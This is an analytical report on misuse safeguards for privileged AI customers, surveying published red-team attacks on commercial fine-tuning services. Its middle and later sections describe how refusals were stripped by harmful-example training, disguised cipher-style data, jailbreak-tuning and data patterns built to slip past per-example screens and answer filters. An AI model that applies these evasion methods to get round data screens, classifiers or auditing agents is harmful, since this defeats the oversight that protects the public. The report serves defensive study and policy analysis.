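# When the attacker is a privileged customer: AI misuse safeguards for enterprise, fine-tuning and trusted-access users

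## Who misuse safeguards are built for, and who falls outside

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers take to stop people from using AI models to do harm, such as writing malware or planning an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own servers or those of their cloud partners. Customers reach the models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests. The developers can therefore check users, block requests, keep records and close accounts.

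Developers have designed most misuse safeguards with an unknown member of the public in mind, but they also give some customers access on different terms. A bank may insist that the developer keep no copy of its prompts. A security firm may need a model that will write attack code, and a software company may want to train the model further on its own documents. A government laboratory may want the filters off so that it can measure what the model can do. These are privileged customers, meaning those whose contract, vetting or product removes or weakens safeguards that ordinary users face. Anyone who can pass for an honest privileged customer can do whatever that customer's exemption allows.

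### One request, five layers

Suppose a stranger opens an ordinary account and asks a chatbot for detailed help in making a toxin.

Vetting means checking who a customer is and what it does before it sends any requests. Ordinary accounts get little of it, since a stranger can open one with an e-mail address and a card. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies that build products on its models to have their users register and log in, and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares more thorough vetting to the know-your-customer checks that governments require of banks.

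A real-time classifier then checks the request. This is a separate automated filter that reads requests or answers as they pass and can block them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that runs one classifier on every incoming request and another on the request and the answer together. Such filters can be narrow. The blocking classifiers that Anthropic switched on with its model Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

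The model behind the input filter is trained to refuse harmful requests. Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to drop its restrictions. How often jailbreaks work varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its jailbreak tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers around it.

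If a stranger finds a jailbreak and gets part of an answer, retained logs of prompts and answers give the developer another chance to notice. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that classifiers that review traffic afterwards can outperform real-time ones because they have more time and computing power. Some misuse also becomes visible only across several conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one method of detecting it, in which software summarizes each interaction and then searches the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level.

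Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context. If they find a bannable offence, the company closes the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. A whole organisation that uses the API can lose access after repeated violations, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. Companies sometimes ban the wrong people. Anthropic counted 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025.

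These layers depend on one another. Reviewers need a flag from a classifier or a log before they can ban anyone, and jailbreaks found in the logs become training data for the next version of the filter. A customer who escapes one layer may therefore weaken others that still formally apply to them.

### The attacker the designers had in mind

A threat model describes whom a defence is meant to stop and how that person would attack. These layers are based on the external-user threat model, in which the attacker is an unknown outsider with an ordinary account who faces every safeguard. Clymer and colleagues state this model explicitly in their worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. Their attacker is a "novice" or "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic starts from a similar attacker, someone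 with a basic science or engineering background who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and must use jailbreaks to get them.

There were good reasons to start with safeguards against strangers. When Anthropic wrote its standard, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks (prompting strategies that work on most questions within a field), and the company regarded them as by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. Strangers are also too numerous to investigate one by one, so a defence that works without knowing who they are is very useful.

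This threat model can also be tested. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the filter on the first question, four got answers to all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed were also less detailed on average than those of a model without safeguards, though Anthropic notes that participants tended to move on once they had a passing answer. The classifiers it later deployed were smaller than those in the challenge, so the figures don't carry over directly.

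Clymer and colleagues turn this kind of result into an estimate of risk, and their equation shows quite precisely what an exemption changes. Let Q be the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) the total time lost to evading safeguards over r requests. Let p_pre(t) and p_post(t) be the chances of success after t days of work, without and with safeguards. Then:

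p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) later. Since few people will put in unlimited time, this delay leads to fewer successes. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get ten a day without safeguards, finishing in ten days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the work takes sixty days.

Suppose the same person instead gets an account on which the developer has switched off the filters and the model no longer refuses. E(r) shrinks to the time needed to get the account, perhaps two weeks spent on an application form and a plausible company website, and the project takes 24 days. More important, vetting now delays the attacker only once, so getting a thousand answers involves the same two-week delay as getting a hundred.

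The safety case must also include an argument that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is a judgment that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That is plausible for a stranger, but a privileged customer has an ordinary commercial motive to ask for their removal, and the developer supplies the means. This is hardly an error in a paper that offers a simplified example for a hypothetical company, but it means the argument doesn't cover real businesses on this point.

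Anthropic's report lists seven variants of the threat. In variant 4, the attacker exploits an exemption for trusted users, either by winning approval as one or by stealing a trusted customer's API key (the string that identifies an account to the developer's servers). The company judged this unlikely because it vets such users, monitors their usage, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements. That may be right, but the support is weaker than for the public-jailbreak variant, where Anthropic could cite red-teaming and estimate how often a jailbreak would be available (one day in five to ten, or less). The report's chapter on effectiveness covers the classifiers and the speed of repairs but has no comparable test of the vetting.

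### Four kinds of privileged customer

Developers' logs mostly exclude enterprises with special data terms. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Filters can still check each request as it comes in, but little data remains to search for patterns across sessions. Anthropic describes its offline monitoring as "subject to retention and privacy constraints", and these constraints apply to many corporate customers.

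Fine-tuning users can change the model itself by training it further on their own data, though they don't receive its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Refusal training works by adjusting those same weights, so further training can undo it. Anthropic names fine-tuning as an example of access that may make safeguards harder to enforce, and requires a new assessment before offering it.

Trusted-access programmes give vetted users a model with fewer blocks in a sensitive field. In 2025, Anthropic's programme exempted organisations from certain classifier actions after checking their legitimacy, basic security and compliance record. Anthropic kept monitoring them and reserved the right to switch the filters back on. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does something similar for security work. Applicants provide identification and a professional use case through its application form, *Request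 Daybreak Access*.

Governments and testing partners may receive a model with reduced filtering because their work requires it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested early copies of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, including "helpful-only" copies, which lack the usual refusals. The capability tests ran with the production classifiers off. This is about as far from ordinary account access as an outside party gets. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from a London defence think tank, examines the security of such access for private evaluators but does not cover government regulators or law enforcement. Compare the Cloud's summary of the findings, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, says there is no common framework for granting or revoking evaluators' access and no standard way of managing their credentials.

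The kinds of privileged customer overlap. A large bank might well have zero data retention, a fine-tuned model and a security team in a trusted-access programme, all under one contract.

### Why developers grant exemptions

The case for exemptions is strong, and commercial interest is only part of it. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often make the same requests. An engineer testing a patch needs an attack that would have succeeded without it. A filter based only on the request must either allow both the engineer and an attacker or block both. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Biology has the same problem, since vaccine research requires knowledge that is also relevant to weapons.

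Exemptions may even protect the filters. Anthropic argues that people have less incentive to look for jailbreaks when the classifiers cover a small range of uses and anyone with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. Without exemptions, frustrated professionals would have a reason to break the system, and they would be among the people best able to do it. Testers also need exemptions, because they have to switch the safeguards off to find out what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

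The data terms a company can accept depend on its duties to other people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes companies in regulated industries that understood the security argument for stored logs but could not accept them. They would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

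None of this makes the exemptions safe, and developers don't claim it does. OpenAI states in the Daybreak form that it expects its extra checks, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse but not to prevent all of it.

### Four routes to harm

Harm can come through a privileged customer in four ways, and they call for different defences. The examples here are invented.

1. **The customer is malicious from the start.** A criminal group sets up a small security consultancy with a website and a few real clients, joins a trusted-access programme, and points the model at a company that never hired it. Vetting is the layer that ought to catch this. It has to tell a front from a young business, and the two can look much alike on paper.

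2. **An insider abuses an honest customer's access.** A technician at a vaccine company uses the firm's biology exemption in the evenings for a project of his own. The developer vetted the company and found nothing wrong, because nothing was wrong. If the company also has ZDR, the only lasting record may be the one it keeps itself.

3. **An outsider uses a customer's credentials.** A programmer at a hospital software firm leaves an API key in code that she publishes, and a stranger copies it. Anthropic pays threat-intelligence firms to look for leaked keys, and in particular for markets in keys from exempt organisations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes penalties for customers who let unauthorised people use a registered account, which should discourage careless sharing but does less against theft.

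4. **An honest customer weakens the model by accident.** An insurer fine-tunes a model on thousands of its own courteous, obliging replies to policyholders, and the model picks up the habit of never saying no. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for AI, reports this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, two models of 2023: training on popular, entirely harmless datasets made them answer more harmful requests, though the damage was smaller than with data chosen to cause it. Vetting is no help here, since the insurer has nothing to hide. If it then puts the model behind a public chat window, the person who misuses it can be an ordinary stranger, who now meets a weaker model than the one the developer tested.

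## Red-team attacks on commercial fine-tuning services

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads sample conversations, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. The developer trains a copy of its model on them and lets the customer send requests to that copy. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had removed most of the model's refusals for less than twenty cents. Other red teams (researchers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) soon did the same to stronger models.

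### Refusals are stored in the weights

A jailbreak prompt has to work on weights that the developer has fixed, whereas a fine-tuning customer can change them. Qi and colleagues write the training step as a search for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ stands for the weights of the developer's finished model. Each example i contains standing instructions sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the answer aᵢ that the customer wants, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The sum shrinks as the customer's answers become more likely. No term in the sum rewards the model for keeping its old refusals, so those refusals survive only if the new training happens not to disturb them.

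Refusal training seems easy to undo. Developers use thousands or millions of examples to teach a model to refuse, and Qi and colleagues undid most of that training with a handful, which suggested to them that it makes fairly superficial changes. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar explanation, that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around a model's abilities and a customer's training can replace the developer's safety wrapper with a neutral one. Stanford HAI points out that the researchers never trained the models on the specific harmful tasks they later tested. If fine-tuning only lifts a restraint, the attacker gets the abilities the model already had, which may be extensive or limited.

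As with the exempted account in the example based on Clymer and colleagues' equation, the attacker spends most of the effort once, before the first request, unless there is also a separate filter to get past. Jailbreak prompts also tend to make answers worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of 38 such prompts in which only two worked reasonably often while leaving the model reasonably capable, and even those two reduced its capability somewhat.

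The developer can still intervene at several points because everything happens on its own servers. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists four: the developer can screen the uploaded data, mix examples of refusal into the training, test the finished model before the customer gets it, and filter requests and answers once the model is in use. Only the filters work independently of the weights that the customer has edited.

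### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and, for comparison, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering eleven kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. Training on a few openly harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama. A subtler attack, whose data contained nothing toxic, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 87.3%.

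OpenAI was already moderating training data at the time, but as far as the researchers could tell, nothing they uploaded triggered the moderation. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing and expected that it might add protections.

GPT-4 was, in principle, a harder target. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) attacked it as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, again by training on examples of compliance with prohibited requests. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of refusal training. They put 59 prohibited requests to the original and the altered model, and one author graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The original gave harmful help with 4 requests (6.8%), three of them borderline, such as an article promoting gambling. The altered model gave it with 56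 (94.9%).

Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245. About $63 of that was for training, which was a guess because OpenAI had not yet priced GPT-4 fine-tuning. The altered model also stayed useful, scoring 0.813 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against the original's 0.820. This result probably matters more to an attacker than the low cost, because a model that complies with every request is of little use if it has lost the relevant knowledge, such as chemistry.

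OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful inputs. When Zhan and colleagues reran the method, their training examples still got through. Pelrine and colleagues tried the same dataset a little later, and the filter blocked it.

Their own tests, published in December 2023, all took place with that filter on. For GPT-4, it rejected openly harmful examples but let through datasets with no harmful content. The most damaging of these datasets raised GPT-4's harmfulness rate on 520 harmful requests from 0.8% to 80.8%. The higher rate depends on a simple prompting technique that the unmodified GPT-4 resisted. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model directly, the rate was only 3.5%, so a developer who checked it with plain harmful questions would have seen very little wrong.

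### Disguised training data

By 2024, OpenAI's filter could catch crude attacks. It flagged 99% of an undisguised harmful dataset that Halawi and colleagues submitted, and rejected the job. They then submitted a dataset that taught GPT-4 to exchange harmful requests and answers in a disguised form that looked harmless, and the filter let it through.

The researchers measured the share of 520 harmful requests with which the model complied, using GPT-4 as the judge. For disguised requests, the share rose from 0.6% to 99.4%. The altered model refused every request in plain English. When the researchers had GPT-4 check the disguised answers as a filter might, it flagged 4.2% of them.

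*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the defeat of a four-tier defence, which slightly overstates the attack's success. The data screen was OpenAI's own, but the researchers ran the safety test, mixed in the refusals and acted as the output filter themselves. A company determined to catch them might have done some of this better.

The attack also made the model less capable. When it used the disguised form, the altered GPT-4 beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on a test of common-sense knowledge and came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the disguise lowered its score by at least the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo itself scored near chance in the disguised form, and when *TrojanPraise* (2026) repeated the method on three small open models, they also failed to learn it adequately. Halawi and colleagues infer that such attacks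 will become more effective as models improve.

Halawi and colleagues had early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning as red-teamers for OpenAI, and they gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing. The general public could not have copied the attack at publication because OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners. Halawi and colleagues recommend a similar restriction, with fine-tuning of the strongest models open only to trusted partners whose use is monitored. This is reasonable, but it makes safety depend more on vetting partners than on filtering. The attack would presumably still work for a partner with bad intentions, or for someone with a partner's stolen API key.

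OpenAI opened fine-tuning more widely for GPT-4o, a newer model. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's defences caught ordinary harmful training on GPT-4o and its smaller version, though the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still picked up a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. The team then tried jailbreak-tuning, or training a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, and GPT-4o's refusal rate fell as low as 3.6%. They devised the method and got it working on the same day.

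Bowen and colleagues also trained 23 open models of different sizes on partly harmful data. The larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 series, where the larger versions were more resistant. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the way Google trained the smaller versions may have made them unusually vulnerable.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in 2025

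Murphy and colleagues tested jailbreak-tuning on the strongest models that each of three companies let customers fine-tune at the time. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and GPT-4. They also fine-tuned three Gemini models through Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data, but Vertex AI did not.

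They scored the models with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests in six categories. A small OpenAI model judges whether each answer is a refusal and, if it isn't, how specific and convincing it is. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer is useless to the person asking.

The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more, and the researchers describe its scores as near the maximum on almost every model. Training GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak scored only about 0.35. Several strong jailbreak prompts, used on models without fine-tuning, scored under 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and under 0.5 on the rest. A training job cost about $50 on average. Attacking GPT-4.1, then the newest OpenAI model open to fine-tuning, took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total.

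The researchers shared their findings with some of the affected companies before publication, to give them time to add safeguards. In a separate study, *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) used harmless-looking training data in an attack that succeeded 72% of the time against Claude Haiku and 57% against GPT-4o. OpenAI paid them a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws.

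In *Illusory Safety*, an interim report from the same group, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) write that developers "barely seem to be even trying" and that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks on closed models. The near-perfect scores therefore come from models that no longer refused and whose answers nobody was effectively filtering. They give little indication of how a fine-tuned model would fare behind the real-time classifiers that developers now place around their strongest systems.

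A filter that reads plain text would not have caught the disguised answers of 2024. But on GPT-4, jailbreak-tuning produced a more harmful model than the disguised method, so an attacker in 2025 had to choose between the more damaging attack and the one that was harder to detect. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports an attack that avoids this tradeoff, getting past language-model classifiers with little loss of the model's ability, but notes that unrestricted fine-tuning is not yet available for the most capable frontier models.

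### What a high harmfulness score means

Murphy and colleagues argue that a company releasing a fine-tunable model should assume it is also releasing an equally capable version without safeguards. There is good evidence that fine-tuning removes the safeguards, but weaker evidence that the resulting model is equally capable of doing harm.

StrongREJECT rewards a direct, specific, confident answer and does not check whether the answer is correct. *Illusory Safety* gives an example of how far this can mislead. One altered version of an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the team read its answers, they found that the training had wiped out its reasoning and badly degraded its responses. (They reported a different, lower-scoring version, after checking by hand that it typically gave detailed answers.)

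General exams such as MMLU are a partial test of capability. After jailbreak-tuning, three of four OpenAI models did about as well as before on a sample of MMLU questions, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. But a model that does well on exams may still be unable to guide someone through making a weapon, and Murphy and colleagues say they did not measure harmful capability. They explain that almost nobody outside the companies does, because researchers can't carry out the harmful act to see whether the instructions work, and a public test detailed enough to measure serious harm could serve as a manual for it.

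Most studies of commercial fine-tuning stop roughly once the model's refusals have been removed. OpenAI went further when it tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the researchers first used training to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, which, with mild adjustment, left general ability intact. They then trained the model further to maximise what it could do in biology, with web browsing, and in hacking exercises.

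The published scores probably overstate what an attacker gained from GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku, because those models had less dangerous knowledge to release. But the scores are not an upper limit on what a patient customer could get by removing a strong model's refusals and then training it for a particular harmful task.

### Attacks that no longer work, and newer ones

Murphy and colleagues found that, by 2025, the methods of Qi and colleagues and of Pelrine and colleagues no longer worked against current systems. OpenAI had blocked the dataset from Zhan and colleagues by the end of 2023. Kazdan and colleagues showed that a simple defence would stop earlier attacks that relied on harmless data. In this defence, the original model writes the first few words of each answer and the fine-tuned model writes the rest.

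Developers did respond, so the early figures shouldn't be taken to describe any service today. But each round of fixes led to a new attack, usually within a year, and attackers had to find only one gap. Part of the difficulty is that a screen that judges training examples one at a time can miss harm spread across many of them. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) examines this problem, though by its own account its attack is not the most practical one available.

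The evidence is also limited by the models tested. The newest model in the 2025 study is GPT-4.1 and the only Anthropic one is Claude 3 Haiku, and both are well behind the systems that developers now guard most closely. The evidence from 2026 has not closed this gap. *TrojanPraise* repeated an older method, but on small open models. The 2026 survey bases much of its account of commercial services on results from Halawi et al. and Murphy et al. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) does return to OpenAI's official service, and studies how a customer might weaken GPT-family models with data that contains nothing harmful. It lists GPT-4o training at $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words), so cost is still no obstacle for an individual who can get access.

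Whether the 2025 results would carry over to a 2026 flagship is therefore a matter of judgment. They might, because the mechanism is general and larger models have mostly learned harmful behaviour faster. But separate filters have improved, and the strongest models are mostly not open to this kind of training.

### Customers who meant no harm

The accidental damage that Stanford HAI describes comes from the study by Qi and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 Turbo once through on each of two popular public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. With the first, its harmfulness rate went from 5.5% to 31.8%, and with the second from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7b-Chat started below 1% and ended at 16.1% and 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own standing instructions.)

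Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than those in other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset tried. A customer who spot-checked the model with a question about bombs might have got a refusal and concluded that the safeguards were intact. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes an educational chatbot, trusts the developer's original safety work, and ends up giving teenagers harmful content.

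They suggest that the new training may overwrite what the model had learned about refusing. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict, so that training the model to oblige people shifts the balance towards helpfulness. Adding examples of refusal to the harmless data reduced the rate for the first dataset from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its level before fine-tuning.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-4 on a sample from the same first dataset and found almost no change, from 0.8% to 1.3%. Other harmless datasets, alone or in combination, raised the figure to between 34.4% and 80.8%, again with their prompting technique. Murphy and colleagues later tried purely harmless data on two newer small open models and found only limited harm. These results don't show that every fine-tuned customer-service bot is unsafe,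 but testing is needed to tell whether a particular one has kept its refusals.

Pelrine and colleagues found another way fine-tuning can cause accidental damage. A small amount of slanted material in an otherwise clean dataset gave GPT-4 a strong bias against a named politician, even when it answered neutral questions. A company that trains on its users' conversations could include such material without noticing, or an outsider could plant it there.

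Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour far outside that task, an effect known as emergent misalignment. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give broadly harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Other researchers then produced the effect in three families of open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but stronger on some questions than others. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, which hints that the weaknesses already existed.

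The datasets in these experiments were deliberately bad, and an honest firm would seldom assemble one. It might still come close by accident, for instance by training a coding assistant on years of its own unreviewed software. Such a model can keep refusing direct harmful requests while its other answers get worse. The harmfulness tests in the attack studies contain only direct harmful requests, so a developer who relied on them could miss the problem.

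## Screening fine-tuning customers, and OpenAI's closure of its service

A company that hosts fine-tuning can first vet the customer, then screen the customer's data, test the finished model and filter its answers in use.

### What each check sees

OpenAI screens the files that customers upload for fine-tuning. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule, under which it rejects a file if too many examples violate its usage policies or if the file tries to make the model produce answers that violate them. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its Azure cloud, described a similar screen in its 2025 documentation. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer is not charged and gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm.

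Screens of this kind work on overtly harmful text. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight attacks from the research literature and ran the training data through OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text. The tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in an ordinary public dataset, including a passage about what death is. For one of the attacks, the researchers had mixed adversarial examples into that same public dataset, as 1% of the total, and the tool flagged none of the adversarial examples.

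So a stricter threshold would mostly have affected honest customers, and some customers already feel unfairly treated. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer insists that a rejected file was clean. Another objects to OpenAI blocking a dataset a month after the customer had built it. Outsiders can't judge such complaints without seeing the files.

Testing the finished model catches problems that aren't visible in the training data, such as the accidental loss of refusals in the insurer example. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including violence, hate and advice on committing illegal acts. Each has a pass threshold, and if too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment and tells the customer which category it was. This feedback helps honest customers repair their data, and presumably helps dishonest customers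 too. Microsoft also tests the model between training and deployment, using its own risk metrics.

How much these tests catch depends on their questions, and several of the attacked models in the red-team studies would have passed a test made of plain harmful requests. The results may also be unstable. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained on the same data with the same settings, and the new model failed a test that the earlier one had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

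The developer can monitor a model once it is in use. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, Peng, Allard and Heidel wrote in its announcement that the company continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. Monitoring after the fact is weaker than filtering answers, because a harmful answer may already have reached the user.

Of the checks on fine-tuning, customer verification is the least evident in OpenAI's instructions. Its guide divides the process into building a dataset, uploading it, creating the job and evaluating the result. None of these steps requires customers to show who they are or what the model is for, though OpenAI may well check that when an organisation opens its account. Customers need only ten examples to start a job.

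An identity check helps keep the other checks effective for longer, though it doesn't show whether a particular file is malicious. If a company rejects a malicious file but doesn't know who sent it, the sender can adjust the data and try again from a new account.

### Harm that no single example contains

Most data screens and answer filters check one item at a time. Davies and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), argue that this approach has a limit that better filters won't remove.

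Banks face a similar problem with money laundering. A criminal splits a large sum into many small deposits, each of which looks like an honest customer's. Checking each deposit more strictly would inconvenience more people without exposing the scheme, so the bank has to look at the deposits together.

Davies and colleagues built training data with the same property. Every example was a permissible exchange that the original model might plausibly have produced, and only a pattern across the whole set was harmful. A filter that blocked those examples would also block the same exchanges from honest customers. The fine-tuned model's answers were also ordinary when read individually.

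The researchers trained GPT-4o on this data through OpenAI's service, then gave it new multiple-choice questions on two forbidden subjects. It answered 98.4% of the explosives questions and all of the copyright theft questions correctly. They also wrote two filters stricter than OpenAI's data screen, one for policy violations and one for anything that looked suspicious. With both filters on, their better attack still scored 96.7% on explosives and 100% on copyright theft. The same filters blocked 66% to 77% of answers from the disguised-data attacks of Halawi and colleagues.

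The argument assumes that the provider permits some legitimate work with harmful text, as it must to serve translators and content moderators. Banning such text from training data while allowing it in later requests would not be enough. In a variant with no harmful text in the training data, the fine-tuned model scored between 69% and 98% when no extra filter was running.

The experiments show less about actual harm. A choice among four options gives the attacker at most two bits of information, and the attacker has to include the right answer among the four. This is much less help than a model writing out a working procedure. Davies and colleagues sketch an extension to free-form answers, but they did not test it and note that it might make the model less capable. Their attacker also starts with a set of similar questions whose answers are known.

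The limit applies only to checks that examine each item separately. A check that compares many items might find the pattern in training data or logged chat traffic. Davies and colleagues also briefly tried to evade this kind of check, and found that a small OpenAI model could still learn a less conspicuous version of the pattern. They did not test that version against a detector, leaving the question to future work.

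### Auditing the whole job

Egler and colleagues tried the more thorough kind of check, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditing agent, a model that investigates by using tools over many steps. The agent can read the training file, question the original and fine-tuned models, run the 330 harmful requests from the study by Qi and colleagues, and execute code. Unlike a fixed test, it can adapt its questions to what it finds in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

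This reveals the disguised attacks. From a few training examples, the agent could work out the disguise, ask both models a harmful question disguised the same way, and compare their responses. The original model could not understand the question, while the fine-tuned model answered it.

The researchers trained eight models with attacks from the literature and five with benign data, all through OpenAI's service, so the attacks had already passed the checks OpenAI ran at the time. They audited each model 20 times. With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, the agent flagged the attacked models in 56.2% of audits (90 of 160) and the benign ones in 1% (one of 100). It detected each of the eight attacks in at least one audit. An agent that could only run the 330 plain requests caught 19.4% at the same false-positive rate, and one that could only question the two models caught 1.4%.

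A 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 honest jobs. If there were also ten malicious jobs, the agent would catch five or six, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. A provider could accept that if a person read the file after each alarm, but hardly if each alarm led to an automatic ban. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by that April. At the same 1% rate, every 100,000 honest jobs would produce 1,000 false alarms.

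The figure of 100 is uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%, or between a handful and more than 500 of the 10,000 customers wrongly flagged. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold using the same audits they report, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The 100 audits covered only five honest models, so they provide little evidence about the variety of real customers.

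False alarms would probably affect some honest customers more than others. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on a protein dataset because it treated the material as false medical information. Another honest customer's model, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The researchers count this as a false alarm because the customer meant no harm, but a provider worried about accidental damage might want to know. They concede that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak even a harmless model, which makes it harder still to tell a false alarm from a real one.

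A detection rate of 56.2% is low against anyone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had the same independent chance of detection, someone submitting three jobs would get at least one through 82% of the time. Verification matters because a provider that knows who its customers are can stop them from trying again after the first detection.

Two other versions of the audit raised no false alarms and may be more useful in practice. An agent without the summarising and coding tools caught 45.3%, and an agent that reviewed ten earlier audits and then investigated for itself caught 49.4%. A basic audit costs about $1 and the average training job in the study cost $120, so eleven audits would add roughly a tenth to the cost.

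Egler and colleagues do not think the agent is ready for production. They expect attackers to write data that the agent can't understand or that misleads it into dropping its suspicions, although their own attempts to distract it failed. The eight attacks did not include the one by Davies and colleagues, so nobody has shown that the agent would detect it. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because Anthropic's safeguards stopped the stronger Claude Opus 4 from dealing with weapons topics or obvious ciphers. An outside auditor who wanted to use Opus 4 would have needed an exemption.

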